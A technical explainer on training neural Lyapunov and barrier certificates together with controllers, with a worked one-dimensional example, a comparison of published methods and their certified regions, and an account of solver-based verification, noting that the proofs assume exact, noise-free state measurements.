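# Neural Lyapunov and barrier certificates trained with a controller, and whether they hold under measurement noise

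## What do Lyapunov and barrier functions prove?

In control theory, a certificate is a function of a system's state that engineers can use to prove something about every future motion of the system without solving its equations of motion. The two most common kinds are Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at a target, and barrier functions, which prove that it avoids unsafe states. The theory of Lyapunov functions is more than a century old, but for most of that time engineers had to find each function by hand. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of the field, describes how a neural network can instead represent the certificate and a training procedure can search for it. The survey credits *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) with being the first to train a controller and its Lyapunov function together, and *PolarNet*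 (2026) still describes this scheme as the common one.

The resulting proof normally assumes that the controller receives the exact state of the system. Real controllers receive measurements that contain errors, so the proof may not hold for them.

### Systems and controllers

The state x is a list of numbers that fixes what the system will do next under any chosen control. For a pendulum it holds the angle and the angular speed. The control u is whatever the controller can choose, such as a motor's torque. The plant is the physical system under control, and in continuous time it obeys a differential equation

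dx/dt = f(x, u).

A controller π computes the control from the state, u = π(x). Substituting this into the plant's equation gives the closed loop, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input, so the starting state determines the whole trajectory. In discrete time, the model is x⁺ = f(x, u), where x⁺ is the state one step later.

A state-feedback controller uses the exact state x. Often the sensors measure only an output y = c(x), which may be part of the state or a nonlinear function of it. Control based on such outputs is called output feedback. The controller can then replace x with an estimate x̂ from an observer, an algorithm that estimates the state from past controls and outputs.

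### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

The idea of a Lyapunov function comes from energy. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) uses the example of a pendulum with friction, whose motion has no simple formula. The pendulum's total energy E changes at the rate dE/dt = −b(dθ/dt)², where θ is the angle and b > 0 is the friction coefficient. Energy can never rise, so the pendulum must end up at rest, and we can conclude this without solving for θ(t).

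A Lyapunov function V generalises this to systems with no useful physical energy. Place the target at x = 0, and let D be a region around it. The conditions are

V(0) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x in D,

dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every other x in D.

The last line uses the chain rule. Multiplying the gradient ∇V by the velocity of the state gives the rate at which V changes along the trajectory. Checking the line at any one state requires only the formulas for V, f and π.

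These inequalities give a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the system converges to the target. The sublevel set, all states with V(x) ≤ ρ, is such a region if ρ is chosen so that the set is closed, bounded and wholly inside D. A trajectory that starts in this set stays there, because V would have to rise above ρ for it to leave, and V only decreases. Since V cannot fall below zero, it approaches some limit v. This limit must be zero. If v were positive, the trajectory would stay among states with v ≤ V(x) ≤ ρ. That set is closed and bounded and excludes the target, so dV/dt has a largest value −m on it, strictly below zero. V would then decrease by at least m every second and pass below v in finite time, which is impossible because V decreases towards v. Since V approaches zero and is zero only at the target, the state converges to the target.

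Boundedness matters because on an unbounded sublevel set, V could keep decreasing while the state went to infinity. The strict inequality also matters, because with only dV/dt ≤ 0 the state still cannot leave the sublevel set, but it might stop or circle before reaching the target. The pendulum's energy satisfies only this weaker condition, since its rate of change is zero whenever the pendulum pauses at the top of a swing. Proving convergence then also requires showing that the pendulum cannot remain there.

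A trajectory that starts in D, where the inequality has been checked, can still leave D even if V decreases all along it. In Tedrake's example dx/dt = −x + x³, the derivative of V = ½x² is −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and positive for |x| > 1. Every start with |x| < 1 therefore converges to zero, and the estimate of the region of attraction is exact. In general the estimate is conservative, because the sublevel sets of V may not match the region's shape. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, give a two-dimensional system that shrinks the state by a tenth at each step. Every start in the square [−1, 1]² converges without leaving the square, but the largest sublevel set of V = x₁² + x₂² that fits inside is a disc, which leaves the corners uncertified. They instead certify the part of a sublevel set that lies in the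 square, after checking separately that the next state stays in the square.

Designers often also want V to decrease at a guaranteed rate. If dV/dt ≤ −λV for some λ > 0, then V decays exponentially, with V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))e^(−λt). Yang and colleagues use the discrete-time counterpart, V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x), so each step removes at least a fraction κ of V.

### Barrier functions and forward invariance

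Safety asks for less than convergence. The state may wander, provided it never enters an unsafe set. A barrier function h describes the permitted states by its sign: the safe set C contains the states with h(x) ≥ 0, and h(x) = 0 on its edge. (Some authors, including those of the 2022 survey, use the opposite sign.) The barrier condition, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state it, is

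dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is α(h) = γh for some constant γ > 0.

The condition makes C forward invariant, meaning a trajectory that starts in C never leaves it. When α(h) = γh, this follows because the derivative of e^(γt)h(x(t)) is e^(γt)(dh/dt + γh), which the condition keeps at or above zero. Therefore h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))e^(−γt), so h stays non-negative if it starts non-negative.

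For other choices of α, the proof uses the condition only at the edge of the safe set, where h = 0 and the condition reduces to dh/dt ≥ 0. By a theorem that Nagumo published in the 1940s, this implies that the set is invariant, provided the gradient of h is nowhere zero on the edge. Without that requirement, the system can satisfy the condition at the edge and still leave the set. For example, if h = −x³ and dx/dt = 1, the safe set is x ≤ 0. At its edge, dh/dt = −3x² = 0, so the condition holds there, but x keeps increasing and becomes positive.

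Earlier barrier conditions were much stricter, requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. If h is a car's distance from a wall, a car ten metres away could never move to nine. Under the newer condition the car may approach, but the permitted closing speed falls to zero as the distance does. Ames and colleagues add that the newer condition is not very restrictive, because if a controller keeps a closed and bounded set invariant, and the gradient of h is non-zero on the set's boundary, then h satisfies the condition on that set for some α.

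A barrier function gives no assurance of progress. A parked car satisfies the condition for ever.

### The running example

A system with a single number for its state is enough to show both proofs in full. The plant is

dx/dt = x + u.

Without control, the system dx/dt = x is unstable, and any small nonzero x grows as eᵗ. The controller is u = −2x, so the closed loop is dx/dt = x − 2x = −x. The target is x = 0 and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. The Lyapunov function is V = x² and the barrier function is h = 1 − x².

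For stability, V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and

dV/dt = 2x·(dx/dt) = 2x·(−x) = −2x² = −2V.

This is negative for every x except zero. Every sublevel set is a bounded interval, so the region of attraction is the whole line. V decays at rate λ = 2, and the distance |x| halves about every 0.7 seconds.

For safety,

dh/dt = −2x·(dx/dt) = 2x².

Inside the safe set, the right-hand side of the barrier condition, −γh, is zero or negative, while dh/dt = 2x² is zero or positive, so the condition holds for every γ > 0. A state that starts with |x| ≤ 1 therefore keeps |x| ≤ 1. At the edge the inequality holds with a margin, since invariance requires dh/dt ≥ 0 and the closed loop has dh/dt = 2.

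In this example, h is 1 − V. Any Lyapunov function V gives a barrier function in the same way, as ρ − V, for the set V ≤ ρ. The safe set here is a sublevel set of V, but a corridor or a speed limit seldom has that shape, so designers usually need a separate h.

A digital controller acts in steps. With a step of 0.1 seconds, and the approximation that dx/dt stays constant during the step, the plant becomes x⁺ = x + 0.1(x + u) = 1.1x + 0.1u. The controller u = −2x then gives

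x⁺ = 0.9x.

(Holding u fixed and solving the plant's equation exactly would give about 0.895x.) V(x⁺) = 0.81V(x), so each step reduces V by 19% and κ = 0.19. The barrier satisfies h(x⁺) = 1 − 0.81x², which is at least h(x), so every safe state has a safe successor.

### Certificates that leave the control open

A control Lyapunov function (CLF) is chosen before the controller, unlike the certificates so far, which described the closed loop under a given controller. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* describes the idea roughly as finding a V that is small only near the target and that some control action can lower from every other state. Formally, V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, its sublevel sets are bounded, and for each x ≠ 0 there is a u with ∇V(x)·f(x, u) ≤ −W(x), where W is positive away from the target. In the running example the requirement is 2x(x + u) < 0, so at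 any x > 0 every u below −x satisfies it. For systems in which the control enters linearly, Artstein's theorem shows that a differentiable CLF exists exactly when there is a stabilising controller that is well behaved away from the target.

A control barrier function (CBF) is the analogue for safety. At each state, some permitted u must satisfy ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)), so whether h is a CBF depends on the limits on u. If the motor in the example could deliver only |u| ≤ ½, then at x = 1 the state would still move outward at dx/dt = ½ under the strongest inward push, and h = 1 − x² would no longer be a CBF.

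The two conditions can allow different controls at the same state. In the example, with γ = 1 and x = ½, the barrier condition allows any u ≤ ¼, including controls that push the state outward, while a decrease in V requires u < −½. Any control below −½ satisfies both. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) calls a CLF and a CBF compatible when such a common control exists at every state of the safe set, and shows by counterexample that having one of each does not guarantee a pair that meets both inequalities strictly. The two conditions routinely conflict in adaptive cruise control, the illustration used in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015). When a slower car appears ahead, no acceleration both holds the driver's set speed and keeps the distance.

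One option is to rank the Lyapunov and barrier conditions. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) combines them in a small optimisation problem that the controller solves as it runs, and tests this on cruise control and lane keeping. In Xu and colleagues' version, the barrier condition is a hard constraint and the Lyapunov condition is relaxed when the two conflict. A safety filter uses only the barrier condition and changes a proposed control as little as possible to satisfy it.

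The other answer is a single function for the whole task of reaching a goal while avoiding an unsafe set. Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, define a control Lyapunov-barrier function (CLBF) as a V with these properties, for some level ρ > 0 and rate λ > 0:

- V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else.
- V(x) ≤ ρ at every safe state, and V(x) > ρ at every unsafe state.
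- At every state except the goal, some control gives dV/dt ≤ −λV(x).

A trajectory that starts at a safe state starts with V ≤ ρ. If the controller always picks a control of the third kind, V falls, so the trajectory cannot reach an unsafe state, where V > ρ. V also decays to zero, which brings the state to the goal.

No CLBF can exist when the unsafe set contains an island, such as a pillar in the middle of a room. V is above ρ on the pillar and at most ρ at the safe states all around it, so it must have a peak somewhere inside that ring. At a peak the gradient is zero, and no control can make V fall. Requiring the third condition only at safe states doesn't avoid the problem. Mestres and Cortés use that weaker definition and show that if the unsafe set has a bounded piece of this kind, there is still no CLBF, and no strictly compatible pair either. Sontag illustrates the reason with a dog,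 a cat and an obstacle between them. Somewhere behind the obstacle the dog must switch from going left to going right, which a continuous controller cannot do.

### Where errors enter

How much an error matters depends on how steeply the functions involved respond to a change in their input. The Lipschitz constant L of a function F measures this. It is the smallest number for which

|F(x₁) − F(x₂)| ≤ L|x₁ − x₂|

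holds for all pairs of inputs in the region of interest. The controller −2x has L = 2. The function x² has L = 2 on |x| ≤ 1, a larger constant on any wider interval centred on zero, and none on the whole line. The theorems above already ask for a controller with a finite Lipschitz constant, at least locally, so that the closed loop has exactly one trajectory from each start. A proof of stability does not by itself supply one. Sontag's plant dx/dt = x + u³ with the controller u = −∛(2x) also has the closed loop dx/dt = −x, and V = x² proves it stable by the same calculation as before, although the controller is infinitely steep at zero.

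Uncertainty can enter a closed loop in three places:

dx/dt = f(x, π(x + e) + d) + w.

The term w is a plant disturbance, an unknown push such as a gust of wind. A wrong value for a mass or friction coefficient is also an error in the plant, but it changes f itself and need not act as an added term. The term d is an actuator error, such as a motor delivering a different torque from the one the controller commands. The term e is the measurement error x̂ − x, where x̂ is the state the controller receives and x is the true state, and its size is at most some bound ε. Sontag writes the closed loop with d and e, while Xu and colleagues study w.

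The first two errors affect the motion after the controller has chosen its input, whereas a measurement error affects the choice itself. One step in the proofs above makes this easy to overlook. The derivative of V starts out as ∇V(x)·f(x, u), with the control u still unspecified, and the proof then substitutes u = π(x). Now x appears in the gradient, in the plant dynamics and in the controller. In the first two, x is always the true state, but the controller receives a sensor measurement, so the substitution is valid only if that measurement is exact. The 2022 survey explicitly assumes a fully observable state in its main definitions, and Yang and colleagues define state feedback by "full access to the accurate state". Even the robust version of the CLBF that Dawson, Qin and colleagues develop, which allows for uncertain masses and friction, uses a controller π(x) that depends on the true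 state.

A certificate proved in this way, for the exact state and an undisturbed model, is called a nominal certificate. When the controller uses a measurement x̂ of the state x, the derivative of V along the real system is ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x̂)), and a nominal certificate establishes its sign only where x̂ = x. In the running example, this derivative is 2x(x − 2x̂), which equals −2x² when the measurement is exact but can be positive or negative otherwise.

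## How are a controller and its certificate trained together?

The conditions on a Lyapunov function involve the controller, so a designer cannot choose the two independently. For example, suppose a cart on a rail has position p and speed v, and the control u sets its acceleration, so dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. The target is p = v = 0. No controller makes V = p² + v² decrease at every state, because its derivative, 2v(p + u), is zero whenever v = 0. The function V = p² + pv + v² works better, and with the controller u = −p − v its derivative is exactly −V. The controller u = −p − 0.1v also brings the cart to rest at the target, after many more swings, but it needs a different certificate because this second V rises whenever the cart passes p = 0.

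A stabilising controller has some certificate under mild conditions. For example, V(x) can be the integral of |x|² along the trajectory that starts at x, wherever that integral is finite and smooth, because it falls at the rate |x|² as the state moves. However, this function may have no formula, and its shape may be hard to fit or check. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses a pendulum whose motor supplies at most a fifth of the torque that gravity exerts on it when horizontal, so it must swing back and forth to gain energy before it can stand upright. Reinforcement learning finds controllers that do this, but earlier certificates covered only small regions near the upright position.

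Starting from the certificate is no easier, because classical methods for turning a control Lyapunov function into a controller need a valid function in advance, and one is generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems (Pauli and Barreau, 2026, *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*). Joint training avoids fixing either the controller or the certificate first.

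### The training loop

Chang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2019) use a loop of two programs, a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts the parameters of the controller and of V by gradient descent on a loss. The falsifier then searches for states where the current pair violates the Lyapunov conditions, and the learner adds these counterexamples to its training data. The loop stops when the falsifier finds none. Most later methods are versions of this counterexample-guided training.

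The loss, which Chang and colleagues call the Lyapunov risk, is the average over sampled states xᵢ of

max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))),

plus V(0)². Each term is zero where its condition holds and otherwise grows with the violation. A true Lyapunov function has zero loss, but zero loss on a finite sample does not make V a Lyapunov function, which is why the loop needs a falsifier.

The running example shows how gradient descent reduces such a loss. Let the controller be u = −kx, with k to be learned, let V = x², and require each 0.1-second step to reduce V by at least a tenth. The next state is (1.1 − 0.1k)x. At k = 0.5 the violation is (1.05² − 0.9)x², or about 0.2x². Raising k reduces the violation, so gradient descent raises k until the violation disappears at about k = 1.51. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so training stops at a controller that satisfies the condition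 with no margin. Several of the methods below therefore train with a slightly stricter inequality than the certificate requires.

Chang and colleagues found it hard to learn a good controller from random initial parameters, so they initialize the controller with the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller computed from a linear approximation of the plant near the target. The initial parameters of V can still be random.

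Later methods remove part of the loss by choosing a form of network that satisfies some conditions for any parameters. Yang and colleagues use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(ηI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

where φ is an ordinary neural network, R is a trainable matrix, I is the identity matrix, η is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Both terms are zero at the target and neither is ever negative. The matrix ηI + RᵀR is invertible for every R, so the second term is positive at every other state. Training then has to achieve only the decrease.

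They build the controller in a similar way. It takes the network's output, subtracts the output at the target, adds the constant control that holds the system there, and clips the result to the actuator's limits. The target is therefore an equilibrium of the closed loop from the start. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that Chang and colleagues' method fails to make the target an equilibrium, so its convergence guarantee is unsound.

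### From solvers to gradient search

Chang and colleagues' falsifier is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any state satisfies a set of conditions. Here the conditions describe a violation, and the solver searches the whole region except a tiny ball around the target. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, Quartz and colleagues, 2022) applies the same kind of loop to a plant with unknown equations. One network learns a model of the plant, and another learns the controller and V together. The loss also penalises a steep V, because an error in the learned model changes dV/dt by at most the size of that error times the size of ∇V.

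*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) moved joint training to discrete time, for plants modelled by a neural network. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) extended it to general plants with a finite Lipschitz constant. Its verifier encloses the plant's equations between linear bounds on small cells and uses mixed-integer linear programming, which is optimisation where some variables must be whole numbers.

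Calling a verifier in every round is slow, so Wu and colleagues find most counterexamples by projected gradient ascent. The search starts from random states, moves each one in small steps that increase the violation, and clips it back into the region whenever it leaves. The full verifier runs only after each block of this training, and the learner keeps any counterexamples it returns for the rest of training. Besides saving time, the gradient search raised the average certified area on a pendulum from 42 to 61 (in units of angle times angular speed) and the share of successful runs from 80% to 100%. On a vehicle path-following task, it raised the success rate from 10% to 100%.

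With the same torque limit on the pendulum, Chang and colleagues' method succeeded in 20% of runs, with an average area of 13. However, Wu and colleagues trained their own method on a square of half-width 12 and the older one on a disc of radius 6. They also reported the first automated certificate for a planar model of a drone taking off and landing, but Yang and colleagues later found that the verification had missed parts of the region. After a correction, the training no longer worked.

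### Decrease only inside the certified region

Until 2024, researchers using these methods trained in two steps. They first chose a box B around the target and required V to decrease at every state in it, then certified the largest sublevel set of V that fit inside B. Yang and colleagues object to both steps.

Their example for the second step is the system described earlier that shrinks the state by a tenth at each step (x⁺ = x + 0.1u with u = −x). The two-step method certifies only a disc and leaves out the corners of the square [−1, 1]², which make up 21% of the square's area. The loss grows quickly with dimension. In a six-dimensional version, the certified ball fills only 8% of the cube.

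The first step can make the problem unsolvable. In the running example, if the control is limited to |u| ≤ ½ and B is the set |x| ≤ 1, the strongest inward control at x = 1 gives x⁺ = 1.1 − 0.05 = 1.05. V = x² therefore rises there under every permitted controller, and training cannot remove this counterexample. Yet the controller u = −2x, clipped to the limit, stabilises the system from every start with |x| < ½.

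Yang and colleagues therefore require the decrease only where V(x) < ρ. Let F(x) = V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x), which is positive when a step fails to remove the fraction κ of V. Their condition is that every x in B satisfies

(F(x) ≤ 0 and x⁺ is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

The certified region is the part of B where V < ρ. A trajectory that starts there stays there, because V does not increase and the next state is in B. In the running example with the limited control, the condition holds for κ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.2, so the certified region is |x| < 0.447.

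The corresponding loss at a state is

max(0, min(max(0, F(x)) + βH(x⁺), ρ − V(x))),

where H(x⁺) measures how far the next state lies outside B and β > 0 is a weight. Outside the sublevel set, ρ − V(x) is negative and the loss is zero. At x = 1 in the example, V does rise, but ρ − V = −0.8 and the state contributes nothing.

Inside the sublevel set, training can reduce this loss by improving the decrease in V or by raising V(x) above ρ, which removes the state from the certified region. Training on this loss alone could therefore shrink the region to almost nothing. To counter this, Yang and colleagues choose candidate states that they want to stabilise and add max(0, V(x)/ρ − 1) to the loss for each, which penalises any candidate outside the region. They set ρ to the smallest value of V on the boundary of B multiplied by a factor greater than one, so that the region can extend along the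 boundary instead of touching it at a point. They also penalise the absolute size of the networks' weights, which indirectly lowers the networks' Lipschitz constants and makes the final verification easier.

During training, the counterexamples come only from projected gradient ascent on the loss. Failing to find a counterexample this way does not prove that none exists, so a verifier checks the final controller and certificate after training. On a planar quadrotor (a four-rotor drone restricted to a vertical plane, with six state variables), the gradient search always found counterexamples under the old condition, while training with the new condition produced a pair that passed verification.

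Long and colleagues relax the requirement that V decrease at every step. They let it rise for a step or two, provided that a weighted average of its next M values is low enough. In Yang and colleagues' framework, this change raised the certified area for the pendulum from 43 at M = 1 to 77 at M = 2 and 90 at M = 3, though for the planar quadrotor the gain from M = 1 to M = 3 was only about 10%. Trajectories that start in the certified region still converge, but they may leave it on the way, so the region is no longer forward invariant.

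### Training on boxes instead of points

A controller and its certificate can be hard to verify even after training has removed every counterexample that a gradient search can find. The verifier computes an upper bound on the violation over a box of states, and this bound can be positive even when the violation is zero at every point in the box. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on the bound directly. Each training example is a box, and the loss is the differentiable upper bound on the violation over that box.

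The bound is too loose to be useful for a large box. After each pass through the data, the learner therefore splits every box whose bound is still positive, along the dimension that gives the lowest loss for the two halves. For the planar quadrotor, the data grew from about 46,000 boxes to 29 million. By the end of training, 95.6% of the boxes had a bound of zero or less, and the verifier settled the rest by splitting them further. The loss also includes a gradient-search term and a term that penalises sampled states outside the region V < ρ when too few samples lie inside it.

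| System | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque limit | 53 | 239 | 505 |
| Path tracking, large steering limit | 14.4 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Cart with a balanced pole | 0.037 | no model | 1.35 |
| Planar quadrotor | no model | 3.3 | 54 |

The table gives the size of each certified region, as Shi and colleagues measured it. Their region for the pendulum covers 88% of the training square, which has an area of 576. Their region for the quadrotor covers 1% of the training box, which has a volume of about 5,400.

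### Estimating the region of attraction first

All the methods so far search inside a region that the designer fixes or grows by hand, which limits what they can certify. Li and colleagues instead use a theorem of Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction. In the version they use, a function W is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, approaches 1 at its boundary and satisfies a differential equation along the motion. One such function is

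W(x) = tanh(a∫|x(t)|² dt),

with a > 0 and the integral taken along the whole trajectory from x. If the trajectory does not converge, the integral is infinite and W = 1. For the system dx/dt = −x + x³, whose exact region of attraction is |x| < 1, the integral is −½ ln(1 − x²). With a = 1 this gives W = x²/(2 − x²), which rises from 0 at the target to exactly 1 at |x| = 1.

The first stage of training fits V to such a function while improving the controller. The learner simulates only a very short piece of each trajectory, as little as 0.01 seconds, and requires V at the start to match the cost of that piece plus V at the end. A gradient search selects half the training states from inside the current estimate of the region and half from places where V is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely pick states inside the region, because even for the four-dimensional cart and pole the final region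 fills less than 1% of the training box. The learner also enlarges the box to contain the trajectories that converge. The second stage removes the remaining violations with ordinary counterexample-guided training.

Without the first stage, or with random instead of guided sampling, no run on the cart and pole or the planar quadrotor produced a pair that passed any check. With both stages, the average region volume was 2,947 for the pendulum and 306 for the cart and pole, against 488 and 0.93 for Shi and colleagues' method. Much of this gain comes from the growing box, because the other method's regions cannot exceed its boxes, which have volumes of 576 and 16. Results also vary between papers. Li and colleagues' five runs of Yang and colleagues' method on the pendulum averaged 71, far below the 239 in the table.

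The largest reported gains have weaker support. The planar quadrotor's region is about 150,000 times larger than before, but a gradient search rather than a verifier checked the decrease across it. For a full quadrotor with twelve state variables, the evidence is that more than a million simulated trajectories converged.

### Structured networks

Two papers from 2026 build more of the certificate's conditions into the structure of the networks. Both use a Polyak–Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet, which computes V(x) as the squared length of G(x) − G(0), up to a constant factor. G is a network that can stretch or shrink the distance between two states only within fixed limits, so V lies between two multiples of |x|² and its gradient is zero only at the target.

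Pauli and Barreau train without a falsifier. At each state they compare the closed loop's velocity with a surrogate that satisfies the decrease condition by design. Let q be the direction in which V rises fastest, and let ω(x) > 0 be a required speed of descent, which a further network learns. If the velocity's component along q is greater than −ω(x), the surrogate subtracts the excess. The real plant can match the surrogate only if the controller produces the same correction, so training minimises the squared gap between the two velocities. The gap equals

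max(0, q·f(x, π(x)) + ω(x)),

so this is again a penalty for insufficient decrease, measured per unit of the gradient's length. The controller is an LQR plus a correction that acts only where the LQR does not reduce V fast enough.

The paper proves that the system converges from every starting state if the gap is below ω everywhere outside a ball around the target. Inside that ball, the linear part already guarantees convergence. The paper does not formally verify the condition on the gap. A check of the decrease on a grid found violations only near the target, but the grid covered only the training region, while the theorem concerns all states. In simulations of a plant with a destabilising cubic term, the LQR converged from 8 of 24 starts and the learned controller from all 24. On a second plant, the Van der Pol oscillator, one learned controller settled in 6 seconds but used a peak input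 of 8,614. Requiring a slower decrease far from the target cut the peak to 29 and lengthened the settling time to 12.6 seconds.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) reuses Wu and colleagues' loop to compare different forms of V. The controller first learns to imitate an LQR, then V trains with the controller fixed, and finally both train together. After verification, the certified box grows ring by ring, without retraining, until a ring fails verification. On the pendulum, this expansion increased the average region from 132 to 821 with the PLNet, from 60 to 324 with a plain quadratic V, and from 40 to 194 with an ordinary network. On path tracking, the PLNet was slightly ahead of the quadratic V before expansion (13.6 against 12.1), but afterwards the quadratic V reached 56 and the PLNet reached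 24. A more flexible V is therefore not always better outside the region where it trained. Tighter limits on G also helped in a test with a single random seed, where the pendulum's expanded region was 1,511 with the tightest setting and 232 with the loosest.

### Barrier networks

*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) cites work on neural barrier certificates from 2020 and 2021. Training a barrier function h requires labels that a Lyapunov function does not need, because the designer must indicate which states are dangerous. A typical loss has three parts, with a small margin m > 0:

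- At samples labelled safe, max(0, m − h(x)) makes h positive.
- At samples labelled unsafe, max(0, m + h(x)) makes h negative.
- At samples where h(x) ≥ 0, max(0, −∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) − γh(x)) penalises motion that breaks the barrier condition.

The gradients of the last term update both h and the controller. A band of unlabelled states between the safe and unsafe samples lets training determine where h crosses zero. Without the safe samples, h = −1 everywhere would give zero loss and certify nothing. Similarly, a Lyapunov region can collapse without a term that enlarges it.

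In the running example, suppose states with |x| ≤ 0.8 are labeled safe and those with |x| ≥ 1.2 unsafe, and h = b − x² with m = 0.1. The labels allow any b from 0.74 to 1.34, and with u = −2x the barrier condition holds for all of them. But if the control is limited to |u| ≤ ½, a state at x = 0.8 moves outward at no less than 0.3 per second whatever the controller does, so the loss cannot reach zero. A state must therefore be labeled safe only if some controller can keep the system out of danger from there on, which a designer may not know in advance. As before, the falsifier searches for unsafe states with h ≥ 0 and for violations of the barrier condition.

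### What the controllers observe

| Method | Source of counterexamples or training states | What the controller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | SMT solver | Exact state |
| Zhou and colleagues | SMT solver | Exact state |
| Dai and colleagues | Mixed-integer solver | Exact state |
| Wu and colleagues | Gradient search, then mixed-integer solver | Exact state |
| Yang and colleagues | Gradient search | Exact state, or exact sensor outputs and an estimate |
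| Shi and colleagues | Boxes covering the region, plus gradient search | Exact state, or exact sensor outputs and an estimate |
| Li and colleagues | Zubov-guided sampling, then gradient search | Exact state |
| Long and colleagues (joint training) | Random sampling and gradient search | Exact state |
| Pauli and Barreau | Random sampling | Exact state |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Gradient search, then mixed-integer solver | Exact state |

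The barrier loss above also assumes the exact state is known. In the two output-feedback variants, the controller uses an observer's estimate of the state, which may start out wrong, but the sensor outputs contain no noise.

State-feedback training assumes that the controller measures the state exactly, because each loss evaluates V, the plant and the controller at the same sample x. A falsifier can choose any x in the region, but it never gives the controller a measurement x̂ that differs from the plant's state. Training therefore produces no counterexample when V decreases for every exact state but fails to decrease for a slightly wrong measurement.

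## What do solvers and samples prove about a trained certificate?

The gradient searches used in training check only finitely many states, but a proof must rule out violations across the whole region.

### Asking a solver for a violation

An SMT solver answers questions about existence, so the verifier gives it the negation of the condition it wants to prove. To show that V is a Lyapunov function on a region D, it asks whether some state x satisfies

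x is in D, x ≠ 0, and (V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ 0).

If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also gives a state that violates the conditions, which is a counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such state exists and the conditions hold throughout D. In the running example, with V = x² and u = −2x, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" because no nonzero x with |x| ≤ 1 satisfies −2x² ≥ 0.

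A trained network has fixed weights, so it is simply a long formula that the solver can take as part of the question. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* illustrates this with a network of two neurons,

g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2,

and asks whether g is negative for some x ≥ 0. The solver returns "unsatisfiable". This case is small enough to confirm by hand, because g increases with x and is already about 0.18 at x = 0. Without the restriction to x ≥ 0 the solver would find a counterexample, since g approaches −½ for large negative x.

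The proof relies on the solver being sound, meaning that it never returns "unsatisfiable" when a solution exists. How much a solver can decide depends on the functions involved. *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2024) uses two solvers. Z3 settles questions about polynomials completely, even over an unbounded state space. For other functions, such as sines or the tanh in a neural network, the paper uses dReal, which needs a bounded region and works only to a limited precision.

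### Near misses and the ball around the target

The solver dReal looks for a state that violates the certificate condition, using a tolerance δ > 0 set by the user. It answers "unsatisfiable" when it has proved that no such state exists, and "satisfiable" when it finds a state that satisfies the negated condition loosened by up to δ. That state may not be a real counterexample, because the original condition may still hold there by less than δ.

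There are always near misses close to the target. In the running example with δ = 0.001, the loosened condition is −2x² ≥ −0.001, which holds for every x with |x| ≤ 0.022, even though V falls at all of these states except the target. A smaller δ shrinks this interval but never removes it, because dV/dt approaches zero at the target for any smooth V. Liu and colleagues call such counterexamples inevitable.

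The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball around the target from the check, as Chang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues do. If we exclude |x| < 0.1 in the example, the largest remaining value of dV/dt is −0.02, and dReal can prove the condition with δ = 0.001.

However, the proof no longer shows that the state converges to the target. Suppose training had produced the controller u = −2x + 0.05 instead. The closed loop is then dx/dt = −x + 0.05, and dV/dt = −2x² + 0.1x is at most −0.01 wherever 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. The check succeeds, but the state settles at x = 0.05. The excluded ball could also contain a small permanent oscillation.

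Wu and colleagues showed what such a check establishes in discrete time. They require V to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ > 0 at every step outside a ball of radius r. Since V cannot fall below zero, the state must enter the ball after at most about V(x₀)/ζ steps, where x₀ is the starting state. It may leave again, but the Lipschitz constants of the plant, the controller and V limit how far it can move in one step. From then on, the state keeps returning to the ball and V stays below some constant times r, so a smaller r confines the state more tightly. These guarantees hold if the controller's output at the target is close enough to the control that holds the system there, and if r is small enough for the resulting set to fit inside the certified region. In their pendulum test, the excluded square has a half-width of 0.1 and covers less than 0.007% of the region.

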